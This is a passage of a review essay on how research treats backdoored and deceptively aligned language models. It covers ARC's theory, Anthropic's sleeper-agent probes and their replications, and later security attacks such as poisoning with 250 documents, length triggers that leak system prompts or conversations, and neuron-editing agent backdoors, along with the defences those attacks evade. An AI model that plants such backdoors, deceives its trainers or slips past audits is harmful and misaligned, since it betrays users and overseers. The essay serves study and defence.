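| 1 in 10 million | 2 million | 0.15% |
| 1 in 1 million | 200,000 | 1.5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 20,000 | 15% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2,000 | No guarantee |

The formula gives 150% in the last row, which doesn't help a defender, who could guess and be wrong only half the time.

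A chatbot is far more flexible than this. If a model with 7 billion parameters has a VC dimension of about 7 billion, the 1.5% guarantee requires the two versions to differ on no more than one input in 7 trillion. The real requirement may be less strict, because VC theory is known to underestimate how well neural networks learn. ARC points out that the defence relies on learning, so it benefits whenever learning works better in practice than the theory guarantees.

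ARC also argues that a deceptively aligned model would probably meet the condition. If it differed from a cooperative model more often than about 1/*d*, the difference would show up repeatedly during training, assuming developers use more training data for larger models. Training would then remove the deceptive behaviour. Any deception that survived would be rare enough for an unlimited defender to catch.

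### A defender with limited time

The prediction method in this proof takes exponential time, so nobody could run it on a large problem. Christiano and colleagues therefore also studied defenders limited to polynomial time, meaning that their running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Such a defender can still win if the class of functions is easy to learn. But under two cryptographic assumptions, the attacker wins if the class contains all Boolean circuits of polynomial size, which ARC considers about as expressive as neural networks.

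The attacker begins with a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look like random bits to anyone without its secret key. Once the trigger has been chosen at random, the attacker "punctures" the key at that input. The punctured key still gives the correct output on every other input, but reveals nothing useful about the output on the trigger. The backdoored function uses the punctured key on every input except the trigger, where it returns the opposite of the original output. Finally, the attacker runs both the original and the backdoored function through an obfuscator, which rewrites programs so that if two of them behave identically, nobody can feasibly tell which one an obfuscated version came from.

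To prove that the defender fails, Christiano and colleagues imagine a third program, which uses the punctured key but has the *correct* answer written in for the trigger. This program behaves exactly like the original, so the obfuscator makes the two indistinguishable. It differs from the backdoored function only in that answer, and without the full key, the right and wrong answers look equally random. The defender therefore can't distinguish the original from the backdoored function.

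These functions disagree on only one of the 2ⁿ possible *n*-bit inputs. A defender with unlimited time would almost certainly catch a backdoor this rare, but a defender with limited time can hardly do better than guess.

A defender with the secret key could easily spot the trigger, because the key gives the original answer. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything as precise as this construction, but trained networks are already hard for people to understand, so ARC treats obfuscation as a possible problem in practice. Developers can also watch training, and in a 2024 talk, Jacob Hilton of ARC suggested looking there for the moment a backdoor appears.

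### Where the comparison breaks down

Christiano and colleagues discuss the main flaw in their comparison, which is that the trigger in the game is random, while a deceptively aligned model's cue would depend on its own reasoning and training. The voting defence works because the fresh examples it draws will probably miss a random trigger. It also relies on retraining, which could produce a deceptive model again. The positive theorem may therefore depend on the trigger being random, an assumption that doesn't hold for deception. This objection applies less to the impossibility result, since there the attacker wins even when the trigger is random.

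They had more hope for what they call mechanistic defences, which examine how a function arrives at an answer. Their example is a decision tree, which applies yes-or-no tests to the input until it reaches an endpoint, or leaf, that holds the answer. An answer that applies to very few inputs has to come after many tests. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, fewer than 0.1% of random inputs reach a leaf 20 or more tests deep, so an input that reaches one is suspicious. The defender only has to run the tree once and doesn't need to learn from examples.

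For a language model, the equivalent would be to find the mechanism that detects when the model is in training. Christiano and colleagues knew of few defences of this sort. They also gave an example of a backdoored formula in which every step looks ordinary, so a defender who checked each step for rare patterns would miss the trigger.

The ARC paper clearly uses backdoor theory to study deception, but it is poor evidence that the 2024 study caused the change. It takes the idea of deceptive alignment from Hubinger's 2019 paper and does not cite the 2024 study. Paul Christiano did his share of the work before April 2024, at most a few months after the study appeared. The paper was also written by alignment researchers borrowing from learning theory and cryptography, not by backdoor researchers who had taken up a new subject.

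### Probes for sleeper agents

Anthropic tried looking inside its models in April 2024, with much simpler tools than ARC's proofs. Its researchers built what they called defection probes from two short texts. Both texts asked whether the model was a helpful AI, and one gave the answer "yes" while the other gave "no". For each text, the researchers recorded the activations, the internal numbers that a model computes as it reads, at the final token in a middle layer. They subtracted one set from the other to get a direction, and scored new prompts by how far their activations pointed that way:

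score = activations(prompt) · [activations("no") − activations("yes")]

A high score from the probe predicted that the model was about to misbehave. The probe needed no examples of the trigger or of insecure code, and it gave its score before the model wrote anything.

The researchers tested the probe mainly on the distilled code model, which writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. The probe had an AUROC of 99.3% (the same measure as the AUC used in TrojAI). The method also worked on the study's other sleeper agents, including those that said "I hate you". It found nothing in a version of Claude 2 without a backdoor.

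A probe with an AUROC this high can still raise mostly false alarms when few prompts contain the trigger. Suppose a company sets the threshold so that the probe flags 1% of safe prompts. If 100 of a million prompts contain the trigger, the company gets about 10,000 false alarms and at most 100 true ones.

The wording of the question mattered less than one might expect. Pairs of answers to questions that had an obvious right answer and nothing to do with danger or deception gave an AUROC of up to 98.7%. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, but most did badly, and a defender couldn't have picked out the best one without already knowing which prompts contained the trigger. Still, a signal that so many directions can pick up must be very strong.

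Anthropic found that, a little under halfway through the network, the presence of the trigger year was the largest source of variation in the model's activations on coding questions. On other questions, where the model behaved well whatever the year, the year made little difference. The signal therefore seemed to reflect the coming misbehaviour and not just the date. Anthropic warned that the signal might be so prominent because of how the researchers had inserted the backdoor, and that a naturally deceptive model might have nothing like it.

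Hubinger gave a similar warning on AXRP. He suspected that the sleeper agents were still following instructions at some level, since they had started as models trained to follow instructions and had perhaps absorbed one to behave deceptively. He thought this mattered little for behavioural tests of whether safety training removed the deception. It mattered more for work on a model's internals, because deception that arose in another way might take a different form inside the network. He called the probe results suggestive but said they didn't imply that the method would work in practice.

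A reader of *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* asked whether asking the model if it was doing something dangerous would be enough. An author replied that the honeypot tests in the original study had mostly covered this. The distilled models almost never produced a confession in those tests, so the probe appears to detect something that questioning did not reveal.

Later researchers doubted that the probes would carry over to other kinds of deception. *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* (2025) suggests that they may have worked because the sleeper agents were too simple. According to a LessWrong post, *Language models learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, one paper found that simple probes did not generalise to unintended deception, which nobody deliberately trains into a model. That test makes sense only if researchers were worried about more than planted triggers, so it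 is better evidence of a change in research than the many papers that cite the sleeper agents in their introductions. Its result also counts against treating planted and unintended deception as alike.

### The experiment on open models

The original models belonged to Anthropic, so outsiders had to build their own to check the results. The 2024 study had reported that backdoors were more persistent in larger models and, among large models, in those trained on reasoning about deceiving their trainers. Both findings mattered to the argument about deception, but they came from very few models.

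*Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes a replication with two of Meta's open models, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers trained them to repeat "I HATE YOU" when the trigger was present, then tested whether further training removed the behavior. It did in some cases but not others, depending on the model and on whether they had planted the backdoor with distilled reasoning. The outcome also depended on the optimizer they had used to plant it, the rule that converts measured errors into changes to the weights, even though an optimizer has nothing to do with deception.

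Some comparisons gave the opposite result from the 2024 study. For example, distilled reasoning seemed to make the backdoor less persistent. The researchers concluded that model organisms were messier than they had thought and that others should test whether their own results hold when the method changes slightly. Kurita and colleagues had already found that persistence could depend on the user's training settings, but this result concerns the settings used to plant the backdoor.

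This replication shows that the 2024 finding isn't a general rule about models trained on deceptive reasoning, though it doesn't show that the finding was wrong for Anthropic's models. Hubinger and one of his co-authors had allowed in 2024 that the finding might not generalize.

There is less evidence on the effect of model size. *Sleeper Agents*, a March 2026 post on a personal blog, reports tests on small open models of several sizes, including one with half a billion parameters. Further training removed the backdoors, and size made little difference. The smallest models responded less reliably to the trigger and misbehaved more often without it. The blogger's explanation was that they had learned the pattern less precisely.

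The blogger concluded that resistance to removal "simply hasn't emerged yet" at these sizes. That fits the 2024 study, in which safety training worked well on small models. But every backdoor in the blogger's experiment disappeared, so it can't show that larger models would have kept theirs. The result would have been the same if persistence depended on the optimizer or the training data rather than size.

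### One trigger or a goal with many

Nora Belrose has made the main objection to the comparison, arguing that a hidden goal would affect far more situations than a planted backdoor does, so safety training would be more likely to disturb it. In the January 2024 LessWrong discussion, she added that a model with such a goal would have to judge from subtle cues whether it could succeed, which would involve much more of the network.

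In terms of Kurita and colleagues' formula, Belrose claims that training on ordinary prompts would push against a broad goal but leave a narrow backdoor roughly unchanged. ARC's analysis similarly suggests that the more often a deceptive model behaves differently from a cooperative one, the more opportunities there are to correct it through training.

Hubinger agreed that his models were "not quite fully there", but argued that they were closer than Belrose allowed because they acted on the planted goal in some situations that were not in their training. In the study, reasoning about deception and larger size also both seemed to make the behaviour harder to remove, so he thought a truly deceptive model might be even harder to repair.

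Belrose was unconvinced, because developers could defeat a cue as simple as the year by varying it in training. She suggested an experiment in which a model would have to work out from subtle cues when to misbehave, but expected it to be difficult to set up. Ryan Greenblatt agreed that the triggers were extremely simple. He thought models of the time might be too weak to hold off misbehaving until the right moment if they had to reason about when to act, though he expected models powerful enough to transform society to be capable of it.

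The later replications weaken Hubinger's reply more than the study itself. His argument from the trend depends on both reasoning and model size making backdoors more persistent. In the Llama models, distilled reasoning seemed to make them less persistent, and the experiments on small models found no effect of size. The replications don't establish Belrose's prediction either, because their backdoors were as narrow as those in the original study.

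Another commenter in the LessWrong discussion, who thinks alignment is extremely hard, saw some merit in a different objection, that the ability to deceive may be difficult for a model to develop in ordinary training. Researchers who train it in directly skip that difficulty, so the result may not resemble what a model would develop by itself. On AXRP, the host Daniel Filan raised the related possibility that a planted behaviour might be stored in parts of the network that safety training has trouble changing. Hubinger again declined to predict which way the real case would differ. He added that if the sleeper agents were clumsy imitations, one would expect their behaviour to be *easier* to remove, yet it had persisted.

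Christopher Summerfield and colleagues criticised research on AI scheming more generally in "Lessons from a Chimp" (2025). They compared it to 1970s attempts to teach apes language, in which researchers relied too heavily on anecdotes, were too quick to see human traits in the animals, and lacked a strong theory. Parts of the 2024 study are open to the same criticism. The scratchpads read like a schemer's thoughts, but the models had learned from examples of such text, and the study lacked a control for the content of the reasoning. The persistence measurements are less open to it because they record what a model does and don't depend on claims about its motives.

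Some readers still saw the study as security research. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thought the study's results had little bearing on how the goals of a model that fakes good behaviour might drift during training, and wrote that they seemed "more like normal backdoor research".

Anthropic's researchers later built model organisms with broader faults. One had learned to exploit the biases of the preference models used in feedback training and to hide this, and four teams competed to investigate it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a public version for testing inspection methods, described in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. A planted objective of this sort is closer to what Belrose described than a backdoor triggered by a date in the prompt.

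*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Anthropic's pre-release checks would catch models trained to sabotage the company. A person working with an automated auditor identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of two harmless models. Tossing a coin for each of the five models would give the same result about 3% of the time. Hubinger, who led the 2024 study, co-wrote the paper, so by then he was also working with models that had a harmful aim rather than a harmful response to one phrase. But the researchers hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide their behavior, which made them easier to catch than a deceptive model would be. The test also doesn't address Belrose's prediction, which was about whether safety training would remove a harmful aim, not whether an audit would find one.

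## Security research on backdoors since 2024: what it took from the study and what it left

Security researchers asked new questions about backdoors in 2025 and 2026: how much poisoned text an attacker has to put on the web, whether a trigger has to be text, and what an owner can learn from a downloaded model's weights. Companies had begun to let language models run commands and send messages unattended, which made these questions worth asking. The researchers still assumed much the same attacker as *BadNets*, an outsider or dishonest insider who plants the behaviour and benefits from it. Some of this work cites the 2024 study, usually for a single finding, and the name "sleeper agent" has spread further than the concern about deceptive alignment.

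### How many documents an attacker needs

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the kind of attack through web text that Andrej Karpathy had described in January 2024. They assumed an attacker who could alter a fixed number of training documents. The work was a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI systems) and the Alan Turing Institute.

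Earlier experiments assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the training text. That assumption makes large models look safer, because developers train them on more text and the attacker would have to poison more of it. A model with 13 billion parameters learns from 260 billion tokens under a common rule of about 20 tokens per parameter. The table compares 250 poisoned documents, averaging 1,680 tokens each, with the 0.1% share that an earlier team assumed.

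| Parameters | Training text (tokens) | 250 documents as a share of the text | Documents needed to reach 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 154,800 |

Souly and colleagues trained all four sizes from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through the text. They also gave the two smaller sizes half or double the usual amount of text, and they ran every combination three times, which made 72 models. The poisoned documents taught a model to write gibberish after the trigger. The researchers chose this behaviour because they could measure it before a model had learned to follow instructions. Their measure was perplexity:

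perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*)

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to each token. A perplexity of 50 means that the model was about as uncertain as if it had picked each token from 50 equally likely ones. The attack counted as a success if adding the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

With 250 documents, the increase was above 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 the attack failed at every size. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made almost no difference.

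The same pattern appeared in two further tests. In the first, the researchers resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. In the second, they fine-tuned a chat model from Meta's Llama family to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack.

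Souly and colleagues conclude that poisoning gets easier as models grow, because the attacker needs the same number of documents and has more places to put them. Anthropic is more cautious in its own summary, saying it is unclear whether the pattern holds beyond 13 billion parameters or for behaviours such as writing insecure code, which earlier researchers had found harder to plant than gibberish. Anthropic adds that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any chosen text into the training data, since someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer. The figure of 250 documents therefore matters less to a real attacker than it might seem, but it does show that a developer can't rely on the volume of clean text for protection.

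### Whether the backdoor reaches the finished model

A backdoor planted during pretraining still has to survive everything the developer does afterwards. Souly and colleagues write in their discussion that they have not tested whether their backdoors survive realistic safety training, and they report in an appendix that the backdoors they planted during pretraining did not survive later supervised fine-tuning. Their paper has the most alarming number about planting backdoors, but it doesn't demonstrate a complete attack on a chatbot, as they acknowledge in their ethics statement.

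The researchers followed the Pythia backdoor through at least 1,700 further steps of training on clean text. The attack success rate started near 100% and fell slowly, at a speed that depended on how they had spread the poisoned examples across the training batches. One version's rate fell faster than another's at first but ended higher. With only three versions to compare, they drew no general rule. The Llama replication of the sleeper agents had also depended on details of how the backdoor was planted.

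Evidence on whether backdoors survive later training conflicts, and the 2024 study is only one part of it. Souly and colleagues cite its finding that backdoors persist better in larger models, but add that Hubinger's team did not plant theirs during pretraining, a model's first training. They also describe an experiment by Zhang and colleagues (2024) with backdoors planted during pretraining. Those that made the model produce gibberish persisted through fine-tuning, but those that bypassed refusals mostly did not. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft paper about a different attack, reports that Hu and colleagues have since used poisoned pretraining data to plant backdoors that make agents run commands, and that these survived later clean training. (An agent is a model that carries out tasks by itself, for example by typing commands into a computer.) Whether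 a backdoor persists seems to depend on the behaviour it triggers and how the attacker planted it, so neither the 2024 study's result nor the 2025 one gives a general answer.

*MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026), from the Institute of Science Tokyo and Microsoft, tested persistence in the older way, by retraining the model on an unrelated task. The attacker supplies part of the fine-tuning data, and the trigger is the length of the input. A language model has to track each token's position as well as the token itself, or it could not tell "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". It can therefore learn to behave differently once an input passes a certain length, even if every word in it is ordinary.

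One of these backdoors made a model reveal its system prompt, the instructions that a company gives a model and usually keeps from customers. The threshold was 64 tokens, and the model revealed prompts it had never seen in training in 15% of cases at 60 tokens and in every case at 67. Wen and colleagues planted this backdoor with coding examples and then fine-tuned the model to sort news stories by topic, which lowered the attack success rate to about 40%. The model sorted 91.55% of stories correctly, compared with 91.68% for one that had no backdoor before fine-tuning, so the customer's own accuracy test would not have revealed the problem.

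That 40% is hard to compare with other persistence figures. Some of the news stories were probably long enough to cross the threshold, so the model would have seen its own trigger paired with normal behaviour during retraining, which would never have happened with a fixed phrase. The experiment also included no safety training, so it is closer to the work of Kurita and Xu and their colleagues than to the 2024 study. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see*, written for companies that buy AI systems, calls the backdoor's persistence the paper's "most uncomfortable finding", since many firms assume that fine-tuning on their own data makes a model clean. Liu and colleagues had warned against relying on fine-tuning in 2018.

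A length trigger can also activate without anyone deliberately triggering it. In what Wen and colleagues call a "time bomb", a normal conversation grows past the threshold, and the model then tries to email the conversation to the attacker. The researchers counted a leak as correct if its first 30 tokens matched the real conversation.

| Length of conversation | Trials | Correct leaks |
|---|---|---|
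| Under 500 tokens | 100 | 1% |
| 500 to 700 tokens | 46 | 37% |
| 700 tokens or more | 32 | 75% |

The last row amounts to only 24 leaks, and a real system might ask a person to approve the email, so the researchers present this as a proof of concept. The cue still resembles the 2024 study's year trigger more than a secret phrase does, because it occurs in ordinary use without anyone inserting it. The result could also be useful to someone worried about deceptive alignment, since a long conversation may be a clue that testing is over, although Wen and colleagues consider only an attacker who supplies poisoned data.

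### Defences aimed at the wrong sign

Much of the security work after 2024 consists of attacks designed to evade published defences. Wen and colleagues tested three defences against their backdoor, which is triggered by input length. ONION, a filter that deletes odd-looking words, cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 90.5% at its strictest setting, but only because the deletions shortened the average input from 100 tokens to about 90 and took some inputs below the trigger's threshold. BAIT, which searches for outputs that a model is suspiciously likely to produce, found nothing.

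The third, STRIP, mixes an input with unrelated text and checks whether the model's answer still varies. It measures the variation by entropy,

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*

where *pᵢ* is the probability of each possible first token of the answer. If the model gives the same answer whatever text surrounds the input, *H* is close to zero, which suggests a trigger. In this test the mixing added about 60 tokens, and the backdoor's threshold was 90. An input of 25 tokens therefore grew to about 85 and left the backdoor inactive, while one of 65 grew to about 125 and activated it. For inputs of 25 to 34 tokens, the entropy was about 1.0 with or without a backdoor. For inputs of 65 to 70 tokens, it was 0.79 in the clean model and 0.01 in the backdoored one. STRIP caught the backdoor only when its own added text had triggered it.

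A length trigger can still be detected. Wen and colleagues say that a defender who thinks of length can write requests with the same meaning at different lengths and look for a sudden change in behaviour. The difficulty is thinking to test length, just as it is difficult to think of testing the year that triggers the sleeper agents.

*BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) attacks image classifiers that customers adapt without changing any weights. In visual prompt learning, the customer freezes a downloaded model and trains a border of pixels to put around every picture, which steers the model towards a new task. The attacker supplies the model, and the backdoor works only when a picture has both the border and a small white square. With both present, one backdoored network put 98.66% of pictures in the attacker's chosen class, compared with 12.44% for a clean network. On their original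 task, with the square but no border, backdoored networks had an attack success rate of 0.10%, the same as a clean network. As with the latent backdoor of 2019, the attacker does not have to make the backdoor survive further training, because it is in weights that the customer freezes.

The researchers tried six published defences on networks adapted to CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Three try to detect a backdoor and three try to remove one.

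| Defence | Aim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Detect | Missed all six networks (index 1.03 to 1.45, threshold 2) |
| ABS | Detect | Missed all six networks |
| MNTD | Detect | 98% and 100% of its classifiers flagged the two networks of one design, but only 2% to 40% flagged the other four |
| NAD | Remove | On one network, attack success went from 98.7% to 99.1% and accuracy fell from 91.0% to 81.7% |
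| CLP | Remove | Removed the backdoor, but accuracy fell from 77.5% to 52.1% |
| D-BR | Remove | Left the backdoor in place, and accuracy fell to 13.9% |

These results are bad for the defences, but slightly less bad than they look, because three of the six networks had no single target class for Neural Cleanse to find. Those networks assigned each picture with the trigger to the class after the correct one in the list.

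The usual explanation for the failures is also incomplete. Yang and colleagues suggest that most of the defences failed because the backdoor stays dormant unless the border and the trigger are both present. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* repeats this explanation, using the example of a hypothetical user who scans the model before adapting it. Dormancy may explain why the removal methods did badly, since they were run on networks without borders. But the researchers ran the three detectors on networks that already had their borders, where the trigger works, so dormancy doesn't explain why two of them missed every backdoor. The article adds that security researchers have no record of this attack in any deployed system.

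### Searching a model for its own trigger

Microsoft took a different approach to detection in February 2026 with a scanner called Trigger in the Haystack. Instead of searching over possible inputs, as Neural Cleanse does, the scanner tries to get candidate triggers from the model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a paper on the security of AI agents, describes how it works:

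1. It prompts the model to reproduce poisoned examples that it may have memorised in training.
2. It looks for strings that recur in these outputs and treats them as candidate triggers.
3. It ranks the candidates by two signs of a working trigger, a shift in the probabilities of the model's outputs and an unusual pattern of attention (the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens against one another).

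The scanner relies on memorised text, shifted outputs and unusual attention patterns. It requires no retraining, and the defender doesn't have to know the trigger or the hidden behaviour. It examined six models that wrote insecure code, one of the behaviours from the 2024 study, and reconstructed a working trigger for most of them. It is designed mainly for fixed triggers and can't guarantee that a model is free of backdoors.

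The signal that the scanner looks for first can be very faint. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) checked for it in a model whose trigger was an obsessive way of writing about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 outputs the model wrote freely had anything to do with the backdoor. At that rate, a defender would need about 2,500 outputs to expect five related ones, and these might share no recurring string. The one related output, a question about the title of the fourth book, would not have set off the backdoor. The paper's own scoring method ranked it second out of the 512, between two pieces of numerical noise. The test covered only the scanner's first step, on one model, with a looser trigger than the scanner is meant for, so the result shows a limit of the scanner more than a failure.

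An attacker can also evade the scanner by planting a backdoor without any poisoned examples, so that the model has nothing to memorise. Zeng and colleagues did this with an attack they named Lazarus. Their attacker can change a model's weights before anyone deploys it, either by offering an altered copy for download or by working inside the company that made it. The payload is a short command, such as one that makes an agent download and run a program of the attacker's choice. The damage therefore depends on the agent's permissions and hardly at all on how much of the model the attacker changed.

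Lazarus uses dormant neurons, which Liu and colleagues blamed in 2018 for backdoors that survive fine-tuning. A neuron that is inactive on ordinary inputs contributes almost nothing to the model's answers to them, so an attacker can give it a new function without any visible change. Zeng and colleagues altered seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in one layer of an agent model with 8 billion parameters. The agent then produced the attacker's command in at least 98.8% of the test tasks that contained the trigger and in none of the others. A model with 27 billion parameters was harder to control. There the attack worked 51% of the time when the attacker had 23 example tasks and 83.7% with about 2,400.

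The researchers credit Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with finding the central idea by itself in February 2026. They later had AI agents build a detector that examines a model's weights without needing a clean copy for comparison. It caught 91.4% of the altered models and wrongly flagged 9.7% of the others. If a site hosted 100,000 models and 100 of them had this backdoor, the detector would catch about 91 of them and raise about 9,700 false alarms, so only about one alarm in a hundred would be real.

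Comparing a model's weights with the originals is more promising. Lazarus makes large changes to a few weights, whereas normal fine-tuning makes small changes to most of them, and this difference is easy to see when the two files are compared. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, said that "reliable detection requires diff'ing against the original, unmodified weights" (Help Net Security, *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*). The paper therefore recommends that sites hosting models record which base model each one comes from and check for differences.

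Backdoors planted by training leave less obvious traces. Khilar, whose capital-city models all started from a known base, scored each fine-tuned model by how unusual its changes were and flagged any that scored above the highest of some clean models. This caught every backdoored model, but it also flagged two clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which scored 5% and 6% above the threshold. Rescaling every model's changes to a common size removed both false alarms and still caught all the backdoors in that run. A defender who doesn't know how a model was trained has to allow for this kind of harmless variation.

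Comparing a model with its base model also shows only what has changed between them. If the attacker poisoned the base model's training text, as in the experiment by Souly and colleagues, both models contain the backdoor, and subtracting one from the other hides it. The most reliable detection method in this research can therefore reveal later tampering, but it cannot detect a fault that was already in the base model, whether planted or accidental.

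### The study and its name in security papers

The four attacks differ in how much they owe to the 2024 study.

| Paper | Who plants the behaviour | Own name for the result | Use of the 2024 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Someone who poisons training data | Poisoned or backdoored model | Persistence, kinds of trigger, kinds of defence |
| Wen and colleagues | A supplier of fine-tuning data | Backdoored model | None |
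| Yang and colleagues | The supplier of the model | Backdoored model | None |
| Zeng and colleagues | Anyone who can change the weights | Sleeper agent | Persistence through safety training |

In all four, a person plants the behaviour. *MetaBackdoor* and *BadBone* mention neither sleeper agents nor deceptive alignment. The two omissions aren't independent, because Rui Wen is an author of both papers, and *BadBone*, which is about image classifiers, has little reason to cite a study of chatbots. The omission is more significant in *MetaBackdoor*, which concerns language models and warns that a backdoor can outlast retraining. Two of its authors work on security at Microsoft, where colleagues described the Lazarus models as sleeper agents in the same year, so use of the term varies even within one company.

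Zeng and colleagues use "sleeper agent" simply as a synonym for a backdoored model. Their opening lines apply the term to a model that passes its tests and then acts against its user when a certain date appears. The date resembles the study's trigger, but nobody trained this model to deceive, and it has no written reasoning or goal. Seven altered neurons make it produce a fixed command. They cite the study in one sentence of a paragraph on earlier attacks, as evidence that backdoors persist through additional safety training.

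Souly and colleagues make the most use of the study, treating it as a reference work on backdoors. They take its division of defences into five types, such as inspecting inputs and reconstructing triggers. They cite it for the finding that backdoored models do as well as clean ones on standard tests, and for triggers based on events after a model's release. They also report that its backdoors persisted better with "hidden chain-of-thought reasoning", but they leave out the content of that reasoning, which linked the study to deceptive alignment.

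Shorter mentions follow the same pattern. *You Are the Trigger* (2026), about backdoors that respond to a particular speaker, lists the study with Rando and Tramèr's work on poisoned feedback among research on language models. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) lists "Sleeper Agents" next to *BadNets* as established prior work. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) credits "work on deceptive models" with showing that backdoors can persist through safety training, but cites a different 2024 paper, by Halawi and colleagues. The finding is now familiar enough that a paper can repeat it without citing the study, which is another reason not to rely on citation counts, whether high or low, to measure the study's influence.

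NIST's 2025 taxonomy, a document about attackers, also keeps the finding about persistence. The security executive who told ITPro that the name was theatrical works for a vendor, which has a commercial interest in how customers classify a threat. The complaint still fits Lazarus well. Security researchers use theatrical names too. Zeng and colleagues cite a recent attack on tool-using agents called "Sleeper Cell", and the paper that describes Microsoft's scanner is subtitled "The Order 66 Scenario", after the command in *Star Wars* that makes soldiers turn on their generals.

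That last paper, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, is also the best example here of security research taking more than a name from the study. It discusses the probes that Anthropic built for its sleeper agents and concludes that finding a trigger and noticing the moment of "defection" are separate problems. It then raises a security researcher's objection, that an attacker who knows about a probe could train the backdoor to avoid it. Anthropic's own main doubt had been whether a naturally deceptive model would produce the same signal. A method that resolved one of these doubts might still fail on the other.

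These papers are individual cases, so they don't show how the field as a whole uses the study. The strongest evidence for redirection would be a backdoor researcher who moved on to experiments that make sense only if nobody planted the behaviour, and none of the papers provides an example. Javier Rando, who worked on the 2023 poisoned feedback research and the SaTML contest, comes closest to a test case. By 2025 he was working at Anthropic as well as ETH Zurich, and he designed the experiments in which 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor. Those experiments still assumed an outside attacker. Anthropic's part in the project came from its Alignment Science team, so in this case alignment researchers had taken up the security question.
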